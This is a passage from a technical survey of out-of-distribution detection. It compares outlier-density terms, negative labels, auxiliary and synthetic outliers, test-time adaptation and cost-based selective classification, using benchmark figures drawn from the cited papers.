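In class-incremental learning, a network learns groups of classes, called tasks, one after another and must later classify inputs from any of them. One approach trains a separate part of the network for each task, then uses an outlier detector for each task to decide which task a new input belongs to. The outliers for one task's detector are the inputs of all the other tasks, and the system stores a few examples of those. The paper contrasts this with ordinary detection, where nobody has data from the true outlier distribution,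 so using a fixed stand-in for it is risky. It cites FLatS as a method that uses one.

The TPL method adds two terms for each task: the inverse of the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class centre in the task, and the kNN distance to stored examples from other tasks. As in FLatS, the sum is not a true log-ratio. But TPL sets the weight by dividing the first term by its average over the training data, which requires no outliers. The full method then combines this score with the largest logit.

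The results are classification accuracies rather than false-positive rates, but they are still informative about detection. The network identified the class correctly about 93% of the time when it was told the task, so most errors came from choosing the wrong task. Across 20 detection methods, the whole system's accuracy also rose with the detectors' AUROC, with correlations between 0.81 and 0.98 on the five benchmarks.

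| Task detector | Average final accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original system | 63.4% |
| Largest logit | 68.7% |
| Ratio of task to other tasks | 71.3% |
| Ratio and largest logit | 76.2% |

Lin and colleagues found that estimating the density of the other tasks' data worked better than assuming it was uniform. In a separate comparison with nearly the same set-up, the Mahalanobis score alone had an average accuracy of 67.6%, about 4 points below the ratio. The outlier term therefore seems to help when its data come from the right distribution. It also needs few examples. Halving the number stored, to 100 for CIFAR-10 and 1,000 for each of the larger datasets, lowered the full method's accuracy only from 76.2% to 75.6%.

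That separate comparison also included ViM, a detector that combines the logits with a measure of how far an input's features lie outside the main directions of the training features. ViM uses no outlier data, yet it reached 72.1%, slightly more than the ratio alone reached with real examples of the outliers. The full method adds the largest logit to the ratio, which raised its result to about 4 points above ViM's. This lead is the best evidence here that outlier data can improve a combination of in-distribution scores.

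### Negative labels for image–text models

CLIP and similar models place images and phrases in the same feature space. They classify a photograph by comparing it with a phrase for each class, so an engineer can add an outlier term without collecting any images. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models*, use thousands of dictionary words for this purpose. Their method, NegLabel, has four steps:

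1. Take the nouns and adjectives in WordNet, a large lexical database.
2. Measure how far each word's feature vector is from those of the in-distribution class names, and keep the 10,000 most distant words as negative labels.
3. For a new image, compute A, the sum of exp(similarity/τ) over the class names, and B, the same sum over the negative labels. The temperature τ is 0.01.
4. Score the image by A/(A + B).

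This score increases with A/B, so it ranks images the same way as log A − log B. Here log A is an energy score over the class names, and log B is an energy score over the negative labels. NegLabel is therefore an example of the plug-in formula with a weight of 1. In practice, Jiang and colleagues divide the negative labels into 100 groups and average the scores over the groups, which limits the effect of a few negative labels that happen to match an in-distribution image.

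With ImageNet-1k as the in-distribution data, the energy score over class names alone had an average FPR95 of 82.2%, while NegLabel's was 25.4%. This comparison exaggerates the value of the outlier term. If an image's similarity to every phrase rises by the same amount, log A rises but A/B does not change. Softmax probabilities over the class names also remove this shift, without needing negative labels. MCM, a detector that uses the largest of these probabilities, had an average FPR95 of 43.9%. It is a fairer baseline, although NegLabel adds up all the class similarities instead of taking the largest.

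Jiang and colleagues also removed parts of their method, which makes it possible to divide up the remaining improvement of 18.5 points.

| Detector | Average FPR95 |
|---|---|
| MCM, no negative labels | 43.9% |
| 10,000 random words | 34.8% |
| 10,000 distant words | 28.2% |
| 10,000 distant words in groups | 25.4% |

About half of the improvement appears with random words. Choosing words far from the class names contributes most of the rest.

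More negative labels help only up to a point. Jiang and colleagues explain the benefit with a simplified detector that counts how many negative labels match an image. Suppose each label matches an in-distribution image with probability 1% and an outlier with probability 2%, independently of the other labels. With 1,000 labels, an in-distribution image matches 10 on average and an outlier matches 20, and FPR95 is about 14%. With 10,000 labels, the averages are 100 and 200, and FPR95 is practically zero.

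Real labels are not independent, however, and the method adds the words most distant from the class names first, so later additions are closer to them. Average FPR95 fell from 36.1% with 1,000 labels to 25.4% with 10,000, then rose to 26.6% with 20,000 and 31.7% with 50,000. Adding more words can therefore make an outlier term less useful.

The method also improved on MCM in five harder tests. With 100 ImageNet classes as in-distribution data and ten similar classes as outliers, FPR95 fell from 60.0% to 40.2%. With the roles reversed, it fell from 2.5% to 1.7%. These results are encouraging for near outliers, but ImageNet takes its class names from WordNet, so the dictionary may contain the names of the test outliers.

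*NegAS* (2026) extends negative labels to object detection, where a model must locate objects in an image as well as name them. It generates labels with a large language model instead of searching a dictionary. The prompt lists the in-distribution classes, and the method discards proposed labels whose feature vectors are too close to those classes. It aims to find labels for objects that look similar to the in-distribution ones but have different meanings, which would make the outlier term more specific than one built from distant words.

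### Gains and losses across detectors

The language-model ratio described earlier also has a fixed outlier term, the pretrained model, and it needs no tuned weight because both terms are log-densities. Zhang and colleagues obtained similar results when they replaced Llama 2 with Mistral. On SNIPS, for instance, FPR95 fell from 41.7% with the plain likelihood to 8.7% with the Mistral ratio. These comparisons isolate the effect of the outlier term only if the plain likelihood came from the fine-tuned model, which it probably did.

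The next table brings together the changes in FPR95 for the three kinds of outlier term. A negative change is an improvement.

| Outlier term | Original score | Test | Original FPR95 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia distance (FLatS) | kNN | CLINC150 | 13.5% | −3.6 |
| | | ROSTD | 0.7% | −0.5 |
| | | Banking77 | 42.0% | −2.0 |
| | | SNIPS | 13.4% | −3.8 |
| Negative labels (NegLabel) | MCM | iNaturalist (plants) | 32.2% | −30.3 |
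| | | SUN (scenes) | 38.8% | −18.3 |
| | | Places (scenes) | 46.2% | −10.6 |
| | | Textures | 58.5% | −14.9 |
| Pretrained Llama 2, 7B | Likelihood | ROSTD | 16.8% | −14.5 |
| | | SNIPS | 39.1% | −36.2 |
| | | CLINC150 | 53.8% | −15.4 |
| | | Enron email spam | 79.8% | −75.5 |
| | | SpamAssassin email | 9.6% | +20.0 |
| | | SMS spam | 8.8% | +39.9 |

Twelve of the fourteen changes are improvements. This count is probably too favourable, because every figure comes from a paper that proposes or advocates the method. The tests also share models and outlier terms, so they are far from independent. Other researchers do not seem to have published a replication of FLatS.

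The improvement depends strongly on the original score. The language-model likelihood and MCM started with high error rates and usually improved by more than ten points. The kNN distance was already a strong detector on three of its four datasets, and the outlier term never lowered its FPR95 by as much as four points. These results would make sense if much of the benefit comes from correcting a defect in the original score, such as the likelihood's preference for short texts.

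Both failures occurred where the original score already accepted fewer than one outlier in ten. In the text messages, the ratio cancelled the evidence from misspellings, as described earlier. Zhang and colleagues give a similar explanation for SpamAssassin, whose emails contain long technical headers that don't resemble ordinary language. The PNG ratio that Schirrmeister and colleagues tested also made detection worse where the plain likelihood was already nearly perfect. Without examples of the outliers, an engineer can't easily tell whether adding an outlier density will improve an existing detector or make it worse.

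A better in-distribution score can sometimes make the outlier term unnecessary. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (Shaheen and Mendelson, 2026) used the language-model ratio as its main baseline, with Gemma 2 models of 2 and 9 billion parameters. The paper's own detector uses sparse autoencoders, which translate a network's internal activity into a large set of features, with only a few active for any one input. The detector lists the ten most active features in each layer, learns from in-distribution texts which features tend to follow each other from one layer to the next, and flags inputs with improbable sequences. It needs neither outliers nor a fine-tuned copy of the model.

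Shaheen and Mendelson report that their detector's FPR95 is comparable to the ratio's on SNIPS, ROSTD and a collection of news articles. On CLINC150, their detector did much worse with the smaller model. They attribute this to the dataset's 150 narrow kinds of request, many of which activate the same broad features.

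## Whether stand-in outliers resemble the ones that arrive

The density ratio is the best score only for outliers that come from the distribution in its denominator, but almost every practical estimate of that distribution uses outliers other than the ones the detector later receives. Much of the disagreement over outlier models is about how well an estimate made from one set of outliers works for another.

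### No detector is best against every outlier distribution

p_in is still a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If outliers are normal with mean 4 and standard deviation 1, the ratio is exp(8 − 4x), which falls as x rises. The best detector with a 5% false alarm rate then flags everything above 1.645 and accepts only 0.9% of the outliers. If the outliers have mean −4 instead, the best detector flags everything below −1.645. Each detector flags inputs on only one side, so it accepts practically every outlier on the other. A compromise is to flag 2.5% of in-distribution inputs on each side, which accepts 2.1% of either kind of outlier. There is no uniformly most powerful test, or one that is best against all the alternatives at once.

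However, a stand-in can differ from the real outliers as long as its density ratio ranks inputs in the right order. For outliers with standard deviation 1 and any positive mean μ, the ratio is exp(μ²/2 − μx), which always falls as x rises, so an engineer who assumed a mean of 1 would get the best possible detector for outliers with a mean of 4. This is why auxiliary outliers can help detect outliers that look quite different from them.

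A stand-in can also make a detector far worse than one with no outlier model. The first section used a stand-in with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1, for which the best detector flags inputs within 0.063 of zero. Outliers with mean 4 almost never fall in that range, so this detector accepts more than 99.99% of them. Thresholding p_in alone accepts 2.1%.

### Dividing the false alarms among several types

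One precaution is to include several types of outlier in the stand-in. Suppose type i has density p_i and weight w_i, and the weights add up to one. The ratio of p_in to this mixture gives the lowest possible weighted average of the types' false-positive rates. The rate for type i cannot exceed that average divided by w_i. With ten equally weighted types and an average FPR95 of 2%, no type can have an FPR95 above 20%.

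The guarantee extends to a new type of outlier if that type's density is at most C times the mixture's density everywhere. The detector's FPR95 on the new type is then at most C times the average. If the new type lies where the mixture has almost no probability, C is too large for the bound to be useful.

Covering more types leaves less of the 5% false-alarm allowance for each. The table compares four detectors on the two kinds of outlier used above.

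| Denominator of the ratio | Inputs flagged | FPR95, mean 0 and s.d. 0.1 | FPR95, mean 4 and s.d. 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant (p_in alone) | more than 1.96 from zero | 100% | 2.1% |
| Narrow outliers only | within 0.063 of zero | 53% | 100% |
| Outliers with mean 4 only | above 1.645 | 100% | 0.9% |
| Equal mixture of both | within 0.056 of zero, or above 2.54 | 58% | 7.2% |

The mixture has by far the best average, but it is worse on each type than the detector built for that type. About 4.4 of the 5 percentage points of false alarms fall on inputs near zero and only 0.6 on the upper tail. This is because the detector flags an input wherever the mixture's density is high enough relative to p_in, and that region covers more of the training data near zero. If the narrow outliers make up only 10% of the mixture, the split becomes 2.8 and 2.2 points, and the two false-positive rates become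 73% and 2.3%. Choosing the weights therefore amounts to guessing how common each type will be.

### Auxiliary outliers on a common benchmark

It takes experiments to tell whether detectors trained on real stand-in outliers also detect the ones that arrive later, and results on test sets that researchers chose for their own papers are poor evidence. The OpenOOD project tests many detectors under the same conditions. Its leaderboard page, *A standardized benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023), covers more than 35 methods and explains that inconsistent evaluation had left it unclear which approaches work.

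*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) compared methods with and without auxiliary outliers. For the CIFAR training sets, the auxiliary outliers were photographs from 597 ImageNet categories. For ImageNet-200, they came from the other 800 categories of ImageNet-1K. The near test outliers for each CIFAR set came from the other CIFAR set and Tiny ImageNet, a reduced, 200-class version of ImageNet. The far ones were images of digits, textures and scenes.

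Outlier Exposure and the plain classifier both use softmax confidence as the score, so comparing them nearly isolates the effect of the outliers. The AUROC figures below come from *OpenOOD v1.5*, and the false-alarm rates come from *RankOOD* (2026), which reproduces the benchmark's results. OpenOOD treats outliers as the positive class, so its FPR95, listed in the table as "false alarms", is the share of in-distribution images flagged when the detector catches 95% of outliers.

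| Training set | Outliers | AUROC, plain | AUROC, Outlier Exposure | False alarms, plain | False alarms, Outlier Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | near | 88.0% | 94.8% | 48.2% | 19.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | far | 90.7% | 96.0% | 31.7% | 13.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | near | 80.3% | 88.3% | 54.8% | 30.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | far | 77.8% | 81.4% | 58.7% | 54.8% |
| ImageNet-200 | near | 83.3% | 84.8% | 54.8% | 52.3% |
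| ImageNet-200 | far | 90.1% | 89.0% | 35.4% | 34.2% |

The training outliers helped a great deal on CIFAR-10 and very little on ImageNet-200. On CIFAR-100, they helped much more with near outliers than with far ones, although near outliers are usually harder to detect. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the training outliers' resemblance to Tiny ImageNet, one of the two near sets, since both come from ImageNet. They conclude that outlier data helps mainly when the test outliers are similar to the training ones.

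The near average of 88.3% for CIFAR-100 may hide a decline on CIFAR-10. An AUROC of 100% on Tiny ImageNet and 76.6% on CIFAR-10 would give that average, and 76.6% is below the plain classifier's 78.5%. The improvement could therefore come entirely from Tiny ImageNet. Bitterwolf and colleagues, who used different training outliers, found no benefit on CIFAR-10 images when the training set was CIFAR-100.

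Training outliers sometimes help little even when they share a source with the test outliers. SSB-hard, one of the near sets for ImageNet-200, takes its images from ImageNet-21K, the larger collection that contains ImageNet-1K. Outlier Exposure used training outliers from ImageNet-1K, but it reduced false alarms on SSB-hard only from 66.0% to 64.7%. SSB-hard covers 980 categories, and a network may not learn to recognise them as new by training on 800 others.

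Three other methods that train on auxiliary outliers did worse than Outlier Exposure on most of these tests. Access to outliers evidently isn't enough to improve a detector, since all three methods had a lower AUROC than the plain classifier on far outliers for ImageNet-200. One of them, UDG, also reduced the network's classification accuracy from 86.4% to 68.1%.

Some methods that use no outlier data have overtaken Outlier Exposure on ImageNet-200, the harder training set. *RankOOD* trains a network to rank the classes by probability in a characteristic order for each predicted class, then checks whether a new input follows that order. Its false-alarm rates on ImageNet-200 were 50.1% for near outliers and 27.7% for far ones, both lower than Outlier Exposure's. Averaged over the three training sets, Outlier Exposure is better on near outliers (34.3% against 44.8%) but slightly worse on far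 ones (34.0% against 32.0%).

### Overlap, similarity and contamination

Auxiliary outliers can also help because they contain the test categories. In the first version of OpenOOD, some categories appeared in both the training and the test outliers. Zhang and colleagues point out that this silently turned detection into ordinary supervised classification. To prevent this, they removed 203 categories related to the CIFAR classes from the 800 ImageNet categories outside Tiny ImageNet. They also removed from the tests 1,203 Tiny ImageNet pictures and 1,305 scene photographs that overlapped with CIFAR. For ImageNet-1K, they left out all methods that train on outliers because it is hard to find images that don't overlap with the test outliers.

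Two photograph collections can still share a style after their common categories are removed, with the same image size, processing and way of framing objects. A discriminator can use all of these features, but outliers in a real deployment may lack them. OpenOOD also excludes two older test sets, resized versions of LSUN and Tiny ImageNet, because visible artefacts make their images trivial to detect.

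In *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Wu, Ye and colleagues (2024) compared auxiliary sets that were more and less similar to the test outliers. They trained a small network on KMNIST, which contains handwritten Japanese characters, and used MNIST digits as the test outliers. The energy score had an AUROC of 89.6% without auxiliary outliers. Fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 photographs raised it only to 91.4%, while fine-tuning on EMNIST, which contains handwritten characters, raised it to 99.8%. The small gain from CIFAR-10 is unsurprising, because a network can reject colour photographs without learning anything about strokes. The larger gain from EMNIST may partly reflect overlap with the test digits, because the full EMNIST collection includes digits as well as letters.

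A larger auxiliary set isn't necessarily better. Outlier Exposure performed worse with YFCC-15M, a much larger collection of web images, than with 300,000 random images.

Another practical problem is that large outlier collections often contain pictures of the training classes. As noted earlier, this contamination leaves the best ranking unchanged but makes it harder to learn. Suppose one region of inputs holds 5% of the in-distribution probability and 50% of the outlier probability, and someone collects 10,000 inputs as outliers. If all of them were in-distribution, about 500 would fall in the region, with a standard deviation of 22. If 10% are true outliers, the expected count is 950, and the excess is easy to detect. If 1% are, the expected count is 545, about two standard deviations above 500. At 0.1%, the excess is under five inputs and practically undetectable. A flexible network in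 effect searches many regions at once, so it will also find excesses of 45 that are due to chance.

### Apple leaves

Specialised tasks are a harder test for stand-ins, because nobody has a large collection of relevant outliers. Shah's classifier of apple-leaf diseases, for example, used 1,600 training outliers from ImageNet-O, a set of photographs that ImageNet classifiers tend to mislabel with high confidence. The test outliers were pictures of cars, textures and flowers, and the flowers were the most similar to leaves.

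| Method | Training outliers | AUROC, cars | AUROC, textures | AUROC, flowers | FPR95, flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | none | 48.2% | 77.5% | 41.5% | 100% |
| Separate yes/no output for each class | none | 75.1% | 84.4% | 79.4% | 74.5% |
| Outlier Exposure | ImageNet-O | 87.3% | 93.3% | 82.6% | 84.7% |
| Energy fine-tuning | ImageNet-O | 93.8% | 94.2% | 95.2% | 21.2% |
| Extra outlier class | ImageNet-O | 100% | 100% | 99.9% | 0.1% |

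Shah's definition of FPR95 doesn't specify which class is positive, so AUROC is safer for comparing results with other papers. By either measure, ordinary photographs were a useful stand-in for flowers, possibly because pictures of apple leaves are very alike. A network pretrained on general photographs, as all of these were, may be able to separate apple leaves from almost everything else.

The results also depended heavily on how the network used the outliers. Shah treats the extra class as an upper bound rather than a competitor because it needs labelled outliers from the start, but Outlier Exposure and energy fine-tuning used the same 1,600 labelled images. The methods differ mainly in their loss and starting point. The network with the extra class was trained on leaves and outliers together, while the other two methods fine-tuned a finished leaf classifier. Shah could not get Outlier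 Exposure to train stably from scratch on a dataset of this size.

Much of the apparent benefit of Outlier Exposure here comes from a very weak baseline. Giving each class its own yes/no output raised AUROC on flowers almost as much, with no outlier data. So did scoring each image by the average distance from its features to its five nearest training examples in the original network, which gave 81%. After energy fine-tuning, the same distance score gave 98%. Training on outliers therefore improved the features as well as the final score, whereas adding an outlier term to an unchanged network leaves its features as they were.

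### Outliers made from the training images

Wu and colleagues make outliers by transforming the training images, so they don't need to collect any. Their method, OEST, cuts out patches, shuffles parts of the image, rotates it, blurs it, adds noise or keeps only the edges. It then fine-tunes an existing classifier for ten epochs. The improved version, OEST*, trains the classifier to give an ordinary image a higher energy score than a transformed one. Because the loss uses only the difference between the two scores, the unknown constant log Z cancels.

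They give a condition under which this works on real outliers. Each class's logit is a weighted sum of the features. If no class's weight vector is longer than B, moving the features a distance d changes the energy score by at most B·d. Suppose an outlier's features lie at distance d from those of a transformed image, and a training image scores more than B·d + γ above that transformed image. The outlier scores at most B·d above the transformed image, so it scores more than γ below the training image.

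The required gap grows with the distance between the outlier and the transformed image. The result doesn't show that training produces a large enough gap, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a trained classifier may not meet the condition.

They tested the transformations separately on CIFAR-10. Their baseline figures match OpenOOD's, so these results also appear to be false-alarm rates at 95% detection. The means below are calculated from the six individual results because two of the printed means don't match them.

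| Transformation | MNIST | SVHN | Places365 (scenes) | Mean of six sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (energy score) | 25.0% | 35.1% | 54.9% | 48.2% |
| Noise | 50.4% | 38.2% | 50.7% | 46.4% |
| Blur | 12.5% | 0.6% | 31.8% | 25.1% |
| Cutting out patches | 0.1% | 19.3% | 21.1% | 23.3% |
| Shuffling parts | 12.7% | 12.3% | 16.0% | 18.3% |
| Rotation | 10.4% | 4.4% | 26.0% | 17.8% |
| All six transformations | 5.0% | 3.8% | 20.1% | 15.3% |

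These results resemble those for the Gaussian mixture. The combination has the best mean, but on each of the three sets shown, a single transformation beats it. Blurred images are an excellent stand-in for house numbers, as are images with missing patches for digits. A poor stand-in can do harm, since training against noise doubled the false alarms on digits.

OpenOOD used the same type of network and the same test sets as Wu and colleagues, so we can compare transformed images with real auxiliary outliers.

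| False alarms | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy score, no outliers | 61.3% | 41.7% | 55.6% | 56.6% |
| Outlier Exposure, ImageNet photographs | 19.8% | 13.1% | 30.7% | 54.8% |
| OEST*, transformed images | 26.8% | 9.6% | 58.6% | 29.6% |

Each stand-in works better on the test outliers it more closely resembles. The photographs work better on near outliers, which include other ImageNet photographs, and the transformed images work better on digits, textures and scenes. The training losses differ too, so the choice of outliers may not explain the whole difference.

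With CIFAR-100 as the training set, OEST* made CIFAR-10 images harder to detect. False alarms rose from 59.2% to 69.9%, and AUROC fell from 79.1% to 75.2%. Wu and colleagues suggest that some transformed CIFAR-100 images overlap with CIFAR-10 images in the network's features, which breaks the condition in their theorem. The same training helped in larger networks, so a stand-in that fails with one network may work with another. With a ResNet-50, AUROC on CIFAR-10 images rose from 82.3% to 94.6%.

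### Learning from unlabelled deployment data

A deployed system receives the actual outliers its detector has to catch, unlabelled and mixed with ordinary inputs. In 2022, Katz-Samuels and colleagues proposed WOODS, a method that uses this mixture. It trains the network to flag as much of the unlabelled data as possible while flagging at most a chosen share of the labelled in-distribution data and keeping its classification loss below a set level.

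The method works without labels because of a simple identity. Let π be the unknown share of outliers in the unlabelled data. The share of that data that the detector accepts is

(1 − π) · P_in(accept) + π · P_out(accept)

If the constraint keeps P_in(accept) at 95%, the first term is fixed. Any further reduction must come from the second term, so training lowers the network's false-positive rate on the outliers in the mixture without needing labels for them or a count of them. Rare outliers are still a problem, because when π is small, the second term contributes little to the total and random variation in the first can hide it.

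Shah tested WOODS on apple leaves, with about equal numbers of leaf images and ImageNet-O photographs in the unlabelled set. Compared with softmax confidence, WOODS reduced FPR95 from 100% to 85.8% on cars, from 94.2% to 59.7% on textures and from 100% to 84.7% on flowers. Energy fine-tuning did much better with the same photographs labelled, at 30.6%, 23.1% and 21.2%. The gap shows how much worse detection is without labels, though the training procedures also differ. The experiment doesn't test the main attraction of WOODS, because the unlabelled outliers were not the cars, textures and flowers used for testing.

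WOODS was also difficult to train. It enforces its constraints through penalties that grow when the network violates them. In Shah's first attempts, the penalties kept growing, validation accuracy fell by 20%, and the energy scores of leaf images dropped from about 8 to nearly zero. Shah had to slow the updates, allow more false alarms and cap the penalties. Shah expects real systems to accumulate a higher share of outliers than the 50% in this test, which would make the task easier. That seems optimistic, since nearly all inputs to many systems are ordinary.

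### Adding detected outliers to the store

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Model-free Test Time Adaptation for Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, update the detector while it is running. In their motivating example, the training data are standard normal and the outliers have mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5. A detector built without information about the outliers flags both tails beyond 1.96 and accepts 47% of the outliers. After observed outliers show that they lie on the right, the detector can flag only the right tail and accept 24%, with the same false-alarm rate. The paper uses a lower threshold, 1.35, which catches 90% of outliers but also flags 9% of ordinary inputs.

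Their method, AdaODD, extends the kNN score:

1. Store the features of the training images, each with a weight of 1.
2. For a new input, find the k nearest stored examples, multiply each distance by that example's weight, and average the results. A large average means a low score.
3. If the score is low enough, add the input to the store as a detected outlier, with a weight κ above 1. If the score is high enough, add the input with a weight of 1.

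Without the extra weight, the detector could accept an outlier because it is close to a stored outlier. Suppose the detector uses one neighbour and flags inputs with a weighted distance above 1. An outlier at (2, 2) is 1.41 from the nearest training example, at (1, 1), so the detector flags it. If the store also contains an earlier outlier at (2.5, 2.5), the nearest distance falls to 0.71 and the detector accepts the outlier at (2, 2). With κ = 5, the weighted distance is 3.5, so the detector flags it.

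On the standard outlier sets for CIFAR-10, average FPR95 was 30.8% for kNN and 7.2% for AdaODD. With ImageNet as the training set, it was 54.0% for kNN and 16.0% for AdaODD. These figures use this report's definition of FPR95. The improvement was much smaller when the outliers were CIFAR-100 images, which resemble CIFAR-10 images. In that comparison, which used features from a different training method, FPR95 was 38.8% for kNN and 34.7% for AdaODD.

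The threshold stays fixed while the store changes, so the share of ordinary inputs that the detector accepts may no longer be 95%. When Zhang and colleagues tested the ImageNet detector again after adaptation, it accepted 93.1% of them. A stricter rule for adding outliers raised this to 94.4% but also raised FPR95 to 30.2%, so part of the original gain depends on the looser rule.

### Early mistakes and rare outliers

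Adding outliers to the store freely is safest when most inputs are outliers. In the standard test, the detector processes only outliers, so it cannot store an ordinary input by mistake. The following estimate shows what would enter the store from the first 10,000 inputs if the detector did not change. It uses kNN's initial error rates and the ImageNet settings, under which AdaODD stores every input it flags.

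| Outliers in the stream | Ordinary inputs stored as outliers | True outliers stored | Share of mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 4,600 | 0% |
| 50% | 250 | 2,300 | 10% |
| 1% | 495 | 46 | 91% |

When outliers are rare, most inputs stored as outliers would be ordinary. One mistake has a limited effect, because the score averages many neighbours. With the CIFAR-10 settings of 50 neighbours and a weight of 5, a single wrongly stored example at a typical distance raises the average by 8%. But unusual ordinary inputs often resemble each other, so each one stored makes the detector more likely to flag and store the next, and the errors can accumulate.

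Zhang and colleagues tested streams that mixed ordinary images with outliers, and the results hardly changed. With house numbers as the outliers, FPR95 was 2.3% for the mixed stream and 2.2% for the stream of outliers alone. This is reassuring for streams with many outliers, but each test mixed whole collections of outliers into the ordinary images, so outliers were not rare.

Stored outliers can also help a detector recognize new types of outlier, even when the images are quite different. When AdaODD processed house numbers and two sets of scenes before textures, its FPR95 on textures was 3.8%, compared with 15.8% when it started with textures. Retraining the network on each detected outlier was less reliable. In one test with the energy score, retraining raised FPR95 on a set of scenes from 10.2% to 50.0%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the increase to noisy updates from single examples.

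They also tried replacing AdaODD's score with a log-ratio based on distances to ordinary examples and to outliers. Average FPR95 was 0.9% when they supplied true outliers, taken from 10% of the test set, but 99.8% when the detector had to collect its own. They attribute the failure to the store of collected outliers, which starts empty and then admits some ordinary inputs by mistake.

Those causes may not be the whole explanation, because AUROC in the failed test was 1.8%. Random labelling errors would pull AUROC towards 50%, whereas 1.8% means the detector ranked nearly every pair in the wrong order. Early mistakes could have reinforced each other until the ranking reversed. The formula could also be at fault, because its sign is reversed as printed. An input whose nearest neighbours are all stored outliers gets a positive score, and one whose nearest neighbours are all training images gets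 a negative score. But the paper gives the same formula for the successful test, so the cause remains unclear.

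## Whether the aim is to separate distributions or to avoid errors

FPR95 and AUROC measure how well a detector separates two distributions, regardless of whether the classifier's labels are right. Someone who deploys a classifier often wants to prevent wrong answers, which is a different task. If a classifier labels a blurred photograph of a cat as a dog, a perfect detector still accepts the photograph because it is in-distribution. A photograph from a new type of camera may come from another distribution, yet the classifier may label it correctly.

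*TrustLoRA* (2025) calls the second task failure detection. The system should accept an input only if it belongs to a known class and the classifier labels it correctly.

| Input | To separate distributions | To avoid errors |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary image, right label | accept | accept |
| Ordinary image, wrong label | accept | flag |
| Shifted image of a known class, right label | flag | accept |
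| Shifted image of a known class, wrong label | flag | flag |
| New class | flag | flag |

In the middle column, any change of distribution counts as out-of-distribution. *TrustLoRA* uses the term only for new classes, but the second row is still a source of disagreement under either usage.

### The best rule when errors have costs

Narasimhan, Menon and colleagues (2024), in *Plugin Estimators for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Detection*, treat the two aims together. Their system may flag only a limited share of inputs, and it should minimise a weighted sum of wrong labels and accepted outliers. Under mild conditions, this is equivalent to charging three costs that add up to one:

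- c_in for flagging an in-distribution input
- c_out for accepting an outlier
- c_err for accepting an in-distribution input and giving it the wrong label

The costs also absorb how common outliers are. Let m(x) be the true probability of the most likely class, given that x is in-distribution. The best decision at x follows from comparing two expected costs. Flagging costs

c_in · p_in(x)

and accepting costs

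c_err · p_in(x) · (1 − m(x)) + c_out · p_out(x)

The system should flag x if accepting costs more. Dividing both sides by p_in(x) gives the rule

c_err · (1 − m(x)) + c_out · p_out(x)/p_in(x) > c_in

The first term is high when the label is uncertain, and the second is high when the density ratio p_in/p_out is low. If c_out is zero, only the classifier's confidence matters, and the rule is one Chow published in 1970. If c_err is zero, only the ratio matters, and the rule is the Neyman–Pearson detector. The scores s2 and s3 from the section on discriminators multiply confidence and the ratio instead, so they generally rank inputs differently.

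Suppose half of all inputs are outliers, and the losses are 5 for a wrong label, 4 for an accepted outlier and 1 for a flagged in-distribution input. Only the relative sizes of these losses matter. The system should flag an input if 5·(1 − m) + 4·p_out/p_in exceeds 1.

| Input | Confidence m | Ratio p_in/p_out | Left side of the rule | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar but ambiguous | 0.55 | 20 | 2.25 + 0.20 = 2.45 | flag |
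| Less familiar, clear | 0.95 | 8 | 0.25 + 0.50 = 0.75 | accept |
| Unfamiliar, clear | 0.99 | 2 | 0.05 + 2.00 = 2.05 | flag |

No threshold on the ratio alone gives these decisions. The ambiguous input has the highest ratio, so any threshold that flags it also flags the other two. Confidence alone fails too, because any threshold that accepts the second input also accepts the third.

### Estimating the rule from data

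A plug-in estimator replaces the unknown quantities in the rule with estimates. Narasimhan and colleagues propose one for each of two data settings.

If only in-distribution data are available, the estimator uses softmax confidence for m and an existing detector's score for the ratio. Narasimhan and colleagues tried two such scores. One is the sum of the absolute values of an input's features, and the other is the residual score, ViM's measure of distance from the main directions of the training features. Neither is a true density ratio, and the scale of the score affects the combined rule, because doubling the score halves the outlier term. They prove that the rule's loss exceeds that of the best rule by at most four times the sum of two average errors, one in the class probabilities and one in p_in/(p_in + p_out), so a poor density estimate weakens the guarantee.

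In the second setting, there is also an unlabelled mixture of ordinary inputs and outliers, as in WOODS. The method trains a classifier together with a discriminator that separates the in-distribution data from the mixture. The discriminator estimates p_mix/p_in, where p_mix is the density of the mixture. If a share π of the mixture is in-distribution, then

p_out/p_in = (p_mix/p_in − π)/(1 − π)

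If a mixture is 90% in-distribution data (π = 0.9) and p_mix/p_in = 1.4, then p_out/p_in = (1.4 − 0.9)/(1 − 0.9) = 5. If the discriminator estimates p_mix/p_in as 1.3 instead, the same correction gives 4, so it turns an error of 0.1 into an error of 1, ten times as large.

The share π is also unknown. At an input that can't be an outlier, p_out is zero and p_mix/p_in equals π, so the method estimates π by averaging the discriminator's estimate of this ratio over such inputs. In their experiments, Narasimhan and colleagues used ordinary held-out images for this step. If some outliers resemble those images, the estimate of π will be too high.

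### Confidence, ratio and combination in experiments

Narasimhan and colleagues tested the estimators with CIFAR-100 as the training set and a test set in which half the images were outliers. At each share of flagged inputs, they counted a wrong label as 0.25 and an accepted outlier as 0.75, then divided the total by the number of accepted inputs. The table gives the average over all shares, and lower is better. The version with no outlier data uses the residual score.

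| Test outliers | Softmax confidence | Energy score | Plug-in, no outlier data | Plug-in, mixture with other outliers | Plug-in, mixture with the test type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.307 | 0.282 | 0.205 | 0.289 | 0.221 |
| Places365 | 0.338 | 0.328 | 0.324 | 0.305 | 0.199 |
| LSUN | 0.323 | 0.302 | 0.240 | 0.243 | 0.209 |
| Textures | 0.344 | 0.327 | 0.264 | 0.249 | 0.218 |

Outliers of the right type gave the best result on three of the four sets, although they made up only 10% of the mixture. The other mixture was 90% random web images, and on house numbers it gave a worse result than using no outlier data.

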